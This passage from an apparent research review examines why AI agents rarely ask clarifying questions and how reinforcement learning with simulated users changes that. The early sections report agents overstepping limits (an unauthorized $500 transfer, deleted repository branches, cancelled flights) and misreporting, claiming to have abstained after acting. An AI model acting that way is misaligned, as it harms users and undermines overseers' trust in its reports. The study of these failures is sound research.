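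Models recognised a missing tool more reliably than missing information. They passed 67% of pairs on average when a tool was missing, but only 28% when two sources of evidence conflicted. When the instruction lacked a necessary detail, as in the price-cache task, scores ranged from 34% to 69%. This pattern would fit training sets that include impossible tasks but few unclear ones, although the benchmark can't show what caused it.

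Liu and colleagues also compared tasks that change something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, with tasks that only produce a report. Models abstained correctly on 58.5% of the tasks that change something and 61.8% of the report tasks, so they were no more careful when a mistake would have had side effects. A pass-or-fail reward would produce this behavior, but so would many other kinds of training that ignore how serious a mistake is.

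In 115 runs (2.6% of those where the agent should have abstained), the agent took the action and then claimed to have abstained. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it were contradictory. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 acknowledged that a required verification tool was missing and made an unauthorized $500 transfer anyway. These agents noticed the problem, but a question can prevent a transfer only if they ask it beforehand.

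If training for autonomy steadily made models less likely to stop, newer models should abstain less. Within the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families, later models got better at acting and worse at abstaining. But abstention improved by 13 percentage points in Claude models and 22 in Gemini models. These comparisons are weak evidence either way. The Gemini gain is the difference between Gemini 3 Flash and the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the Claude models tested also came from different size classes.

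### Training that rewards pausing

Developers can reward asking. In a post on trustworthy agents, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes building training scenarios that put the model in ambiguous situations and reinforcing its choice to pause instead of making an assumption. Anthropic also favours seeking clarification over acting on assumptions in the document that sets out Claude's intended character, which also shapes its training. Asking therefore earns reward in at least part of the training of a model trained this way, but Anthropic doesn't disclose how large that part is compared with tasks the model completes alone.

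Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people used the finished model in 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in late 2025 and early 2026. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

A second analysis in the same study grouped the reasons why Claude stopped:

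| Reason for stopping | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

So at least one widely used agent still asks questions after its developers trained it extensively for autonomous work, which counts against any claim that such training must eliminate asking. The post on trustworthy agents also presents the usage data as a sign of what training in ambiguous situations achieved, but the data can't support that because they include no version of Claude without that training.

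The doubling also does not show that Claude asks at the right moments. An agent that asked about one gap in ten on every task would ask twice as often on complex tasks if those contained twice as many gaps. Anthropic cautions that some questions may be unnecessary and that product features may affect the figures. One is Plan Mode, in which Claude presents a plan for approval before starting. Claude itself classified the sessions because privacy rules prevented people from reading them.

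On HIL-BENCH, an independent test, Claude Opus 4.6 found more of the gaps in SQL tasks than any other model, but its questions on software tasks were the least relevant. Anthropic's engineers have recorded Claude deleting remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, and trying to change the structure of a live database. They attribute these incidents to the model being "overeager".

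### What prompts and products contribute

An agent may not ask questions because its instructions tell it not to. *Proceed Without Asking*, by the Claude Code user elliotmilco, describes a passage in the program's system prompt stating that the user "is not watching in real time and cannot answer questions mid-task". The passage tells the agent to go ahead with reversible actions that follow from the request, and to stop only for destructive actions or real changes of scope. elliotmilco was watching at the time. This is one person's account, and the program inserts the passage only under certain settings. But when the passage is present, an agent that guesses instead of asking is following its instructions, so its behaviour is not evidence of how reinforcement learning affected it.

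Prompting can also get models to ask questions. In *Asking What Matters*, GPT-5 asked an average of 5.1 questions per software task when it had a separate step for clarification. *ClarEval* gives models short, incomplete programming problems and checks their replies for clarifying questions. GPT5-Coder, a programming model, recovered 95% of the missing technical details over a conversation. In the HIL-BENCH tests, where the agent decided whether to ask, GPT-5.3-Codex found 23.5% of the gaps in software tasks. Although the models and tasks differ, the contrast fits Vijayvargiya and colleagues' finding that models could ask useful questions but didn't unless prompted.

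That finding fits both explanations. If the prompt were the cause, better instructions would bring the questions back, but a model would also ask only when told to if its training had never rewarded asking on its own initiative. The shared program in HIL-BENCH helps a little in separating the two explanations. A common prompt could reduce every model's questions, but it is unlikely to explain, on its own, why Claude found 61% of the SQL gaps and GPT-5.3-Codex found 14%.

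How often an agent asks for confirmation depends even more on the product. Claude Code originally asked the user to approve each action by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a new default for several subscription plans, in which a separate classifier checks each tool call and blocks actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. After a block, Claude usually finds a safer route or asks the user. The program returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Because the product changed, a user who now sees fewer permission requests can't conclude anything from that about the model's habits.

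Anthropic's engineers report that users accepted 93% of manual permission requests. If the other 7% were exactly the actions that users didn't want, asking every time would be worthwhile only where an unwanted action was more than about fourteen times as bad as an interruption. Deleting a database is easily that bad, but naming a variable badly isn't. The true share of unwanted actions may be higher, because people sometimes stop reading the requests when they see many of them. The program can decide when to interrupt for permission without any change to the model, but it can't supply a missing requirement, such as how long to cache a price, because no classifier can determine what the user wants.

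*AgentAbstain* includes a limited test of how the surrounding program affects abstention. Models with downloadable weights abstained correctly on 53.1% of the tasks where they should have stopped, and closed models on 62.4%. The two groups had run in different agent programs, but the gap remained when Liu and colleagues switched the programs for four models, so at least part of it seems to come from the models.

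### What models learn by imitation

Reinforcement learning is also only one stage of training, and Kong and colleagues note that developers now commonly merge several specialised models into one through distillation. In their experiment, the teacher model that had learned by trial and error waited for its customers, but the student model trained on its feedback didn't. A released agent could acquire the same fault when developers combine models, even if none of the specialised models has it.

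Example-based training before reinforcement learning can have a similar effect. Golubev and colleagues' model, for instance, was never trained to imitate a turn containing only a question. If a model already seldom asks after this stage, reinforcement learning with no user can reduce its asking only slightly. Developers could find out which stage reduces asking by counting the model's questions after each one, as Kirichenko and colleagues did for abstention in Tülu.

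### Noticing a gap and acting on it

The simplest rival explanation is that agents don't ask because they don't notice that anything is missing. For example, a model that is sure a price stays valid for an hour has no reason to ask how long it lasts. Trinh and colleagues had a language model classify more than 3,600 failed attempts, and the GPT models largely fit this explanation. On SQL tasks, 76% to 88% of their reasoning failures came from a false belief they never questioned, and access to the question tool barely changed how they failed.

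Claude Opus 4.6 more often noticed a problem and continued anyway. In 45% of what the classifier called its alignment failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted an answer. *AgentAbstain* provides similar evidence. In tasks where the reason to stop emerged during the work, 74% of the failures came after a tool had returned the relevant information. The agents may not always have understood what that information implied, so 74% is an upper limit on the share of these failures in which they knowingly continued.

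The incentive argument predicts that a model will submit its work without asking even when it notices that its instructions are incomplete. If the model doesn't notice, that suggests it has had too little practice with such instructions.

*Not Every User Says It All* tested directly whether models notice missing information, by asking them which booking details a customer had not yet given. The 4-billion-parameter agents named 62% to 65% of the missing details, but also 53% to 58% of those the customer had already supplied, so they could hardly tell the two apart. The much larger gpt-oss-120b named 75% of the missing details and only 2% of those already supplied. These figures are rough because some of the labels behind them later proved wrong. Reinforcement learning with a simulated customer left the small agents' results unchanged, so on this measure it neither taught nor removed the ability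 to notice a gap.

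## Adding a simulated user to the training environment

To make a question worth asking during training, a developer has to add a simulated user to an ordinary user-free task and leave the instructions missing some information that the user can provide.

Suppose the original instruction for the price cache says to keep each price for one hour, and the hidden tests check this. The developer shortens the instruction to "add a price cache" and gives the original to a language model that plays the user. The agent gets an ask action, a tool that passes its question to the simulated user and returns the reply. The hidden tests stay the same. An agent that guesses passes 30% of the time, and one that asks passes 90% of the time if the user always replies. If the reward counts only passing tests, asking now earns 0.6 more on average, minus the penalty for an extra turn, so the developer doesn't have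 to reward questions directly.

### Taking information out of a task

Keeping the original grader saves work and makes scores comparable with those on the original tasks. *LHAW* (2026), which turns long agent tasks into underspecified ones, copies the task definitions and grading scripts of an existing benchmark and adds an ask tool. Its system prompt also includes a warning that the task may lack critical information. In training, a warning like this would lead the agent to ask more questions, giving reinforcement learning more examples to learn from, but the agent might then ask less when the warning is absent.

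Removing a fact from the instruction doesn't give the agent a reason to ask if it can easily find the fact elsewhere. *AM-Bench* (2026) uses a language model to draft six underspecified versions of each task, including one that omits the goal and one that makes it unclear which file or person the instruction refers to. The drafting model must also check the names, descriptions, outputs and error messages of the agent's tools for anything that reveals the missing information. A note about the one-hour limit in the cache's repository, for example, would make the question unnecessary. A simulated user who volunteers too much has a similar effect. In *UserProxyBench* (2026), agents that succeeded asked 0.26 fewer questions per task when the user disclosed more than it should, and they earned the same reward.

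### UserVille

Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, built a training environment of this kind, called UserVille, and a training method called PPP (for productive, proactive and personalized). They had a language model rewrite each prompt to keep at most one key detail. The average software issue shrank from 194 words to 11, and the average research question from 97 to 18. One research question was where in Nepal an author had worked as a biotechnologist, and it included details of a paper he had published in 2021 with eight co-authors. This was rewritten as "Which company employed an author who had worked in Nepal?" Many answers would fit the rewritten question, but the grader still accepts only the answer to the original.

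The agent in these experiments is Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 36 billion parameters, and GPT-5-Nano plays the user. On the software tasks, the agent reads a repository and lists the functions that must be edited to fix a bug. The test score is F1, which combines the share of listed functions that are correct with the share of correct functions that the agent listed. On the research tasks, the agent looks for an answer with a search tool, and the answer is scored as right or wrong.

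Each simulated user also has one of 20 preferences about questions. One user wants short questions, another answers only at the beginning, and another wants no questions. Sun and colleagues used 12 preferences in training and kept 8 for testing, such as wanting every question in Italian, in JSON (a data format) or with a joke. Each training task appears 13 times, once in its vague form for each of the 12 training preferences and once in its precise form.

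When the agent asks a question, the simulated user classifies the effort of answering it:

- Low effort means that the answer is in the precise prompt.
- Medium effort means that the user can't answer and says something like "I don't know".
- High effort means that the answer requires information beyond the precise prompt, so a real user might have to read code or documentation to find it.

The reward is the sum of three parts, for task success, question quality and fit to the user's preference:

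$$R = R_{\text{task}} + R_{\text{question}} + R_{\text{preference}}$$

The question part adds 0.05 if all the agent's questions take low effort, and subtracts 0.1 for each medium-effort question and 0.5 for each high-effort one. The preference part adds 0.05 if the agent fully complies, and otherwise subtracts an amount that depends on the preference. For example, an agent loses 1 if it asks anything of the user who wants no questions. It loses 3, more than the whole task is worth, if it asks nothing of the user who wants at least three.

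### What clipping does to the reward

Before computing a rollout's advantage, Sun and colleagues clip its reward, which means that they raise anything below 0 to 0 and lower anything above 1 to 1. Their formula is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{\text{clip}(R_i, 0, 1) - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

On a task where success is all-or-nothing, clipping cancels much of the question reward. The table leaves out the preference part and assumes that an agent that asks nothing gets no bonus:

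| Result | Question asked | Reward before clipping | Reward after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | None | 1 | 1 |
| Success | One, low effort | 1.05 | 1 |
| Success | One, medium effort | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Success | One, high effort | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Failure | None | 0 | 0 |
| Failure | One, low effort | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Failure | One, medium effort | −0.1 | 0 |
| Failure | One, high effort | −0.5 | 0 |

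So the bonus affects the reward only when the agent fails. Because the penalties affect it only when the agent succeeds, an agent that is going to fail anyway can ask any number of useless questions without lowering its reward.

The formula uses the unclipped rewards for the mean and standard deviation, so if the code follows it literally, an update can make every successful rollout in a group less likely. Suppose all eight rollouts in a group succeed, seven after a good question and one without asking. The mean is then about 1.04, but every clipped reward is 1, so all eight get an advantage of about −2.6. Clipping the rewards before averaging them would avoid this, and the actual code may do so.

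Clipping matters less when the task reward gives partial credit. If the software tasks were scored by F1 in training, as they are in testing, an agent with an F1 of 0.6 would get a reward of 0.65 after a good question and 0.1 after a high-effort one, and clipping would change neither. Sun and colleagues say only that the task reward measures whether the agent completes the task.

### What the trained agent learned

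The most quoted result is a rise in F1 from 44.11 to 64.50. The paper's introduction presents this as the benefit of interaction, but according to the results section, the agent could not ask questions in either case. It scored 44.11 with vague prompts and 64.50 with precise ones. The difference of about 20 points is therefore roughly how much an agent gains from having all the missing details. On a scale from 0 to 1, that is about 0.2, four times the 0.05 bonus, so most of the incentive to ask probably comes from the answers themselves.

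Giving the untrained model an ask action did not improve its score, but training did, as the next table shows for vague prompts. The question score is the percentage of sessions that were low effort for the user. If the agent asks nothing and gets a vague task wrong, the session counts as high effort because the user has to find and correct the mistake. The preference score covers only sessions with at least one question.

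| Model and training reward | Software: F1 | Software: question score | Software: preference score | Research: correct answers | Research: question score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-OSS-36B before training | 38.59 | 43.70 | 69.07 | 18.20 | 37.60 |
| Task success only | 56.77 | 42.45 | 57.43 | 25.45 | 39.60 |
| Task success and preference | 53.35 | 37.75 | 94.21 | 23.00 | 44.79 |
| Task success and questions | 55.48 | 87.15 | 47.25 | 26.60 | 47.42 |
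| All three (PPP) | 56.26 | 75.55 | 89.26 | 26.63 | 47.69 |
| GPT-5, for comparison | 55.83 | 36.60 | 12.96 | 22.50 | 43.15 |

Adding the question reward raised the question score by 38 to 45 points on software tasks, but by only 3 to 8 on research tasks. Clipping may be part of the reason. Research answers are either right or wrong, and even the best agent got about three quarters of them wrong in testing. If it failed as often in training, most of its bad questions went unpenalized. But the two kinds of task differ in other ways, and the agents had only 450 research questions to train on.

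After PPP training, the agent asked at least one question on all the vague software tasks, up from 50%, and on 85% of the vague research tasks, up from 51%. It still seldom asked when the prompt was precise. Sun and colleagues conclude that it learned to recognise ambiguity, but an agent could do as well on the software tasks by asking whenever the prompt is very short, since the vague prompts average 11 words and the precise ones 194. HIL-BENCH is a harder test because it requires the agent to find a few missing facts in an otherwise detailed instruction.

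During training, the agent went from asking an average of about 0.5 questions per software session to 1.2. Most of the increase came from low-effort questions. Medium-effort questions first became more common, then rarer, so the agent seems to have learned to ask before it learned what the user could answer. When Sun and colleagues left out the question reward, medium- and high-effort questions kept increasing.

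### Transfer to other users and tasks

The agent trained only with GPT-5-Nano as the user, but it also performed well when other models played that role, with F1 ranging from 54.66 with GPT-4o to 58.06 with GPT-5. It also got better at following all eight preferences it had not seen in training. An agent trained without the preference reward got worse at following one of them, a request for JSON, which it followed almost every time at the start of training but only about 30% of the time by the end.

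Training on finding the right functions also affected how the agent fixed bugs. On 100 software tasks with vague prompts, its success rate rose from 29% to about 36%, and the average number of questions it asked rose from 0.1 to 1.8. With precise versions of the prompts, its success rate fell from 55.8% to about 53%. With so few tasks, either change in success rate could be due to chance, but the increase in questions is too large for that.

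In a later study, 33 people with programming experience worked with three agents on 100 tasks each. The PPP agent asked questions in 98% of sessions, compared with 35% for the baselines, and participants found the number of questions about right in 79% of cases. They gave it an overall score of 3.75, compared with 3.45 for the original model and 3.79 for GPT-5. But it resolved only 71% of problems, compared with 70% for the original model and 85% for GPT-5, and some participants complained of generic or excessive questions. Participants could also see the full issue and the reference solution, so they knew at least as much as the simulated user, while some people who write vague requests know less.

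### Training on task success alone

The agent trained only on task success is the closest test of whether an available user is enough. It had vague prompts, an ask action and a user who replied, but its reward ignored how it asked. Its F1 on software tasks was 56.77, about the same as PPP's 56.26, so it didn't need the question reward to do the task well. Its question score fell slightly on software tasks, from 43.70 before training to 42.45, and rose by two points on research tasks. Sun and colleagues write that training on task success harms interaction. That is clearly true of the preference score, but the final question scores changed little.

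The question score can't distinguish an agent that asks too little from one that asks badly, because both lose points. Preliminary experiments with the question reward help with this:

| Question reward | Questions per session | Good questions per session | Share that were good |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.65 | 2.39 | 51% |
| Penalties only | 0.81 | 0.72 | 90% |
| Penalties and bonus | 1.10 | 1.02 | 93% |

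Without bonuses or penalties for questions, the agent asked far more questions than the untrained model, which averaged half a question per session. This supports the argument about absent users, which implies that agents should ask more once somebody answers. The support is weaker if these runs kept the preference reward, because one of the twelve training users penalizes an agent for asking fewer than three questions. Sun and colleagues do not report how many questions the agent asked when trained on task success alone.

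The inequality *a*(*s* − *q*) > *c* may explain why about half the questions were useless to the user. When there is no penalty for asking, *c* is zero, so any question with some chance of helping is worth asking. A useless question doesn't lower the reward either, so training doesn't discourage it. Questions take up a real user's time, but a reward that counts only task success doesn't account for that.

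The penalties cut bad questions from 2.26 per session to 0.08. They also cut good questions by more than two thirds, and the bonus restored only some of them. The agent may not have needed the rest, since *Asking What Matters* found that performance on underspecified software tasks often levels off or declines as agents ask more questions.

In at least one other environment, a reward for the result alone did improve the questions. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, to write descriptions for an image generator. The researchers removed one to fifteen details from a detailed description of a photograph and gave the full version to a simulated user. The agent had to ask exactly as many questions as there were missing details. Its reward was the share of those details that appeared in its final description, with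 no bonus for asking.

Training raised that share from 27.7% to 78.2%. When the agent could not ask anything, it recovered 14.8% of the details before training and 13.6% after, so the improvement came from better questions rather than better guesses. The fixed number of questions probably explains much of the difference from UserVille. An agent that wastes a question loses the chance to recover another detail, even though the reward doesn't penalize the question itself. Asking was also almost the only way for the agent to raise its score, whereas an agent looking for faulty functions can raise its score by searching the code more skilfully.

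When the trained agents could decide when to stop asking questions, they asked too few, and the share of missing details they recovered was on average 7 to 13 percentage points lower than when the number of questions was fixed. In training, they had never had to decide when to stop.

### Credit for a turn or for the whole conversation

A useful question often brings the agent no immediate reward. In a game where the agent must guess what the user is thinking of, it may get no reward for four good questions and then a reward of 1 for the correct guess. The training algorithm has to assign some of the credit for that reward to the questions.

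In *UserRL*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of adding a simulated user to training. They built eight environments, most of them with a simulated user, and used five for training and three only for testing. The tasks include planning a trip, guessing what the user has in mind and finding out what the user really wants. The agent can receive rewards at any turn.

The simplest scheme gives each turn only its own reward. The formula in *UserRL* then subtracts the group's average score for whole episodes from that reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. If the average and standard deviation are both 0.5, the correct guess has an advantage of +1, but each of the four questions that led to it has an advantage of −1, so the update would discourage asking them. In practice, training with this scheme quickly collapsed, and Qian and colleagues left it out of their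 main comparison.

They also compared two ways of scoring a whole episode. One adds up the rewards from all turns. The other gives less weight to later rewards:

$$R_{\text{sum}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t \qquad\qquad R_{\text{discounted}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{\,t-1} r_t$$

Here *r<sub>t</sub>* is the reward at turn *t*, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a correct guess is worth 0.81 on the third turn and 0.66 on the fifth, while the undiscounted sum is 1 for both. Discounting therefore lowers the return for each question asked, without a separate penalty. The reduction is small compared with the gain from a useful answer. If the agent with the price cache asks on its first turn and finishes on its second, its expected return is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, compared with 0.3 for guessing at once.

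The table shows average scores over all eight environments for Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters:

| Credit given to each turn | Score for the episode | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same for every turn | Sum | 0.466 | 0.508 |
| Same for every turn | Discounted | 0.527 | 0.565 |
| Own reward, rescaled so that zero becomes 0.5 | Discounted | 0.515 | 0.534 |
| Own reward plus discounted later rewards | Discounted | 0.490 | 0.554 |

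Discounting the episode's score helped both models, and giving every turn the same credit worked best. The more elaborate schemes did not distinguish clever questions from irrelevant ones; rescaling, for instance, gives every unrewarded turn the same value. The averages depend heavily on travel planning, which makes up 471 of the 1,010 test cases and accounts for more than half of the 8B model's gain from discounting.

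The training helped much less with clarifying questions in an unfamiliar setting. Qian and colleagues used one environment, where the agent must find out what the user wants, only for testing. The untrained 4B model scored 1.74 there. The best of the four trained versions scored 1.81, and the other three scored between 1.60 and 1.74. These differences are uncertain because the environment has only 40 test cases, but they are much smaller than the rise in the model's overall average from 0.293 to 0.527. Practice with a simulated user may therefore need to include the kind of question developers want the agent to ask.

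Qian and colleagues first fine-tuned their models on example conversations in which GPT-4o played both the agent and the user. Models that skipped this step stopped improving early. In *InfoPO*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) retrained the best *UserRL* setting without this step, as a baseline for a method that also rewards the agent for getting informative replies. The baseline's conversations became shorter from the start of training, and it often acted before it had enough information. The 4B model's average score over three benchmarks still rose from 0.326 to 0.416, so, as in UserVille, the agent got better at its tasks without getting better at asking.

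Discounting may have contributed to the shorter conversations, since it favours early rewards. Another likely cause is that many groups of rollouts gave the model nothing to learn from because every rollout in the group had the same result. Early in training, this happened in 31% to 42% of groups on two of the benchmarks, and in 76% to 81% of groups on τ²-bench, where tasks are long and these small models usually fail. An agent there can ask the right question, get the answer and still fail at a later step, in which case it gets no more reward than if it had guessed.

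## When the simulated user is unlike a real one

The simulated users in these training environments are usually easier to ask than real people. They have the answer in their instructions, and they reply to almost every question clearly and within seconds. In the inequality *a*(*s* − *q*) > *c*, *a* is therefore close to 1, *s* is close to its maximum and *c* is close to zero. A real user may be in a meeting, may not know how long a price should stay valid, or may answer only half the question.

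For the price cache, this hardly matters, because asking is worthwhile as long as users answer more than one question in thirty. It matters more for minor details. Suppose a usable answer raises the chance of success by only 0.05, and a real user gives one only a third of the time. An agent trained with a user who always answers learns to ask, because the 0.05 gain exceeds the 0.02 penalty for asking. With the real user, the average gain is only about 0.017, which is less than the penalty. The agent also gets no practice at handling answers that are incomplete or never come.

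### How simulated customers differ from people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared how 451 people and 31 language models played the customers in 165 tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, with the same agent. About 29% of the people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and 15% were polite, compared with 49% of GPT-4o's. Some simulators also put more details into each message. UserLM-8B, a model fine-tuned to imitate users, gave almost twice as many order numbers and similar identifiers per message as people did.

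Zhou and colleagues' agent, GPT-5.2, completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports a wider gap, with success rates of 82.4% to 84.4% when three leading models played the customers. But it gives the same 63.6% for people, although it names GPT-5.5 as the agent. If it reused Zhou and colleagues' figure, part of its gap comes from using a better agent with the simulators.

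The average gap was smaller in *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), which used 18 retail tasks chosen so that an agent's success rate with a simulated customer ranged evenly from 0% to 100% and averaged 50%. With people in the United States, the same agent averaged 45.2%. Its success rate was 50.6% with speakers of Standard American English but only 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, so the simulator represented some customers much better than others.

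The agent succeeded 30.8% of the time with people on tasks it had never completed with the simulator. Some of that difference may be chance, because Seshadri and colleagues sorted the tasks using only five attempts each. An agent with a 20% chance of completing a task will fail five times in a row about a third of the time.

Instructing a model to behave more like a person may not make it a realistic simulated user. Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt for GPT-5-mini based on the differences they had found between simulated and real users. Some of the model's behaviour became more human, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100 in a small test.

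### Training with a customer who is partly inaudible

These comparisons concern testing. *Not Every User Says It All* examines whether incomplete replies, one of the differences, also matter in training. The researchers split the simulated customer's replies into sentences and replaced sentences with an "inaudible" marker at a rate of 0, 0.2 or 0.4. A customer might use three sentences to ask to return a water bottle, give the order number and request a refund to the original card. If the second sentence is masked, the agent can tell that something is missing but not what it was.

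The opening message always arrives in full. The context of gpt-oss-120b, the model playing the customer, still contains its own complete replies, so it doesn't show what the agent missed. The task and the customer's information stay the same at every rate.

The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3.5 models with 2 and 4 billion parameters at each masking rate, then tested each trained model at every rate. Besides the retail tasks in τ²-bench, they used ToolWOZ, in which the agent books restaurants, hotels and trains. The table gives the 4B model's success rates in percent:

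| Replies in training | τ²-bench, full replies | τ²-bench, 20% masked | τ²-bench, 40% masked | ToolWOZ, full replies | ToolWOZ, 20% masked | ToolWOZ, 40% masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.7 | 40.5 | 32.0 | 77.3 | 72.6 | 69.0 |
| Full | 53.9 | 51.0 | 41.2 | 85.5 | 80.5 | 74.6 |
| 20% masked | 45.1 | 39.2 | 40.2 | 84.0 | 82.4 | 77.1 |
| 40% masked | 47.1 | 42.2 | 39.2 | 85.9 | 80.5 | 74.8 |

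The model trained with full replies lost 12.7 points on τ²-bench when 40% of the customer's sentences were masked. The untrained model lost 14.7 points, so the weakness existed before training. Training with masked replies didn't fix it. The two models trained that way scored slightly below the one trained with full replies at 40% masking, and 7 to 9 points below it when nothing was masked.

On ToolWOZ, some masked training gave a gain of about three points at the highest rate, but three runs of a single configuration differed by as much as 6.1 points. Neither mixing the rates during training nor raising the rate gradually from 0 to 0.4 gave a gain larger than this variation between runs.

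The tests could have missed a benefit of a few points from masking replies. The τ²-bench figures come from 34 tasks with three attempts each, and repeated evaluations of the same untrained model differed by up to 4.9 points. But a large benefit is unlikely. The 4B models trained with masked replies did worse than the one trained with full replies in 22 of 24 τ²-bench comparisons at different stages of training, although all 24 came from only three training runs.

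Masked training changed how customers talked to the agent. When the agent received everything the customer said, conversations with the 4B model trained at 40% masking contained 28.7 customer sentences, compared with 19.1 for the model trained with full replies, but they had no more customer turns. Longer, more repetitive replies protect against lost sentences, but they would take a real customer more effort.

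*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* reports a similar result for impatient simulated users. Its impatient user stops answering at a random point, on average after about two thirds of the agent's questions. The researchers expected this to teach the agent to ask its most valuable questions first. But in tests with impatient users, the agent trained with them recovered 65.9% of the missing details, compared with 69.1% for the agent trained with a user who always replied. This may be partly because a user who stops early gives the agent fewer answers to learn from.

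### One question or many

Prompting an agent to ask more questions may not raise its success rate when users give incomplete replies. *Not Every User Says It All* added a warning to the ToolWOZ prompt that the customer's reply might be incomplete, and told the agent to ask for a repeat before calling a tool. The agent then asked five times as often after a masked reply, but its success rate at 40% masking changed by +1.9 points without training and −1.2 points after training with full replies, both within noise.

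To measure what a question was worth at a particular moment, they selected 150 conversations at a point where masking seemed to have removed something the task needed. They copied each conversation and continued it four times under each of several conditions:

| Change to the conversation | Gain in reward, in points | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the masked reply | 11.0 | 100% |
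| Ask the customer to repeat, once | 4.5 | 41% |
| Tell the agent which booking details are missing | 1.5 | 14% |
| Ask whenever something is masked | 1.3 | 12% |

One well-placed question recovered more than asking at every gap, although each gain has a standard error of more than a point. Asking at every gap uses turns on sentences the task may not need, and the masking can also remove parts of the new replies.

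The researchers later found a mistake in how they had selected these conversations. Their script matched original and masked replies sentence by sentence, and consecutive "inaudible" markers caused mismatches. In 39 of the 150 conversations, the masking had removed no required booking detail, and six more had partly wrong labels.

In the 105 correctly labelled conversations, restoring the reply gained 11.8 points and asking once gained 3.0, so one question recovered 25% of the possible gain instead of 41%. In the 39 conversations with no missing booking detail, one question recovered 7.2 of 7.7 points. The sentences lost from those conversations may have contained preferences or search criteria. The researchers give no corrected figures for the other two conditions, so the comparison between one question and many still depends on the flawed selection.

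The agent already asked for most of the needed identifiers that masking hid. In 5,210 training conversations on τ²-bench at 40% masking, when the masking hid an order number, address or similar value that the task needed, the agent asked for it in 76% of cases. The agent got 94% of these missing values, mostly because the customer repeated them. In the 2.8% of conversations where it never got a needed value, the score was 28.9 points lower, so these conversations account for only about 0.8 of the 12.7 points lost.

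The researchers conclude that the agent fails to identify which requirement is still open. This explanation is plausible, but telling the agent which details were missing barely helped, and most of the loss remains unexplained. Real users may be even harder for the agent, because people don't mark the details they leave out. The success rates also don't measure side effects, such as the agent going ahead when the customer's "yes" is lost.

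### Giving each turn its own credit

A bonus for recovering lost information also failed to help, so the researchers changed how training assigns credit. Under ordinary GRPO, a repeated failed search and a later question about the missing date get equal credit when the booking succeeds. Their method, State-Grouped Policy Optimization (STAGPO), compares individual turns as follows:

1. Before each action, the agent writes a note that the customer can't see. It lists what the task needs, what is still missing, and the last three tool calls with their results.
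2. A program reduces the note to a short key. On ToolWOZ, the key consists of the pending booking or search, which details are known, and how the last tool call ended. It records that the agent knows the day, for example, but not which day.
3. Training groups turns that have the same key and come from different rollouts of the same task. It keeps a group only if the turns come from at least three of the eight rollouts.
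4. Each turn in a group gets a return, which is the rollout's final reward multiplied by 0.95 for every turn that remained. Training compares this return with the group's average.
5. Training adds the result to the rollout's ordinary advantage. Turns that belong to no group keep only the ordinary advantage.

For turn *t* of rollout *i*, which ends at turn *T<sub>i</sub>*, the advantage is

$$\hat{A}_{i,t}=\frac{R_i-\bar{R}}{\sigma_R}+\frac{0.95^{\,T_i-t}R_i-\bar{G}}{\sigma_R}$$

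where $\bar{G}$ is the average return of the turns in the group. The method also limits the second term to between −3 and 3.

Suppose four of eight rollouts succeed, so the ordinary advantage is +1 for a success and −1 for a failure. Three of the rollouts reach a point where the agent has found a restaurant but doesn't know the day:

| What the agent does next | Result | Return | Added advantage | Total advantage |
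|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the day | Books three turns later | 0.857 | +0.63 | +1.63 |
| Asks for the day | Books five turns later | 0.774 | +0.46 | +1.46 |
| Books without the day | Fails | 0 | −1.09 | −2.09 |

The update now favours asking at this point more strongly than it favours other turns in the successful rollouts. The agent's notes don't need to be correct for this to work, because turns from rollouts that contain the same mistake still share a key and remain comparable.

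The next table shows success rates on ToolWOZ for the 2B model. The supervised start is a short round of fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning, on 33 of the model's own successful conversations.

| Method | Supervised start | Replies in training | Tested with full replies | Tested with 40% masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | No | 40% masked | 78.7 | 72.0 |
| GRPO | Yes | 40% masked | 70.5 | 62.5 |
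| STAGPO | No | 40% masked | 74.8 | 67.1 |
| STAGPO | Yes | 40% masked | 84.1 | 76.8 |
| STAGPO | Yes | Full | 82.3 | 72.9 |

With the supervised start, STAGPO beat the best GRPO result by 4.8 points at 40% masking, but without it STAGPO did worse than GRPO. The method needs different rollouts to produce matching notes, and the supervised start seems to make this more common. The share of turns that belonged to a group rose from 30% early in training to 48% at the end with the supervised start, but fell from 24% to 19% without it. A model that wrote notes but trained without the grouping scored only 60.1%, so writing notes isn't enough on its own.

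Most of STAGPO's gain doesn't depend on training with masked replies, so better credit for individual turns helped a good deal. Masked training added little or nothing for the 4B model, which reached 80.8% at 40% masking after training with full replies and 81.5% after training with masked ones. It added more for the 2B model, 3.9 points.

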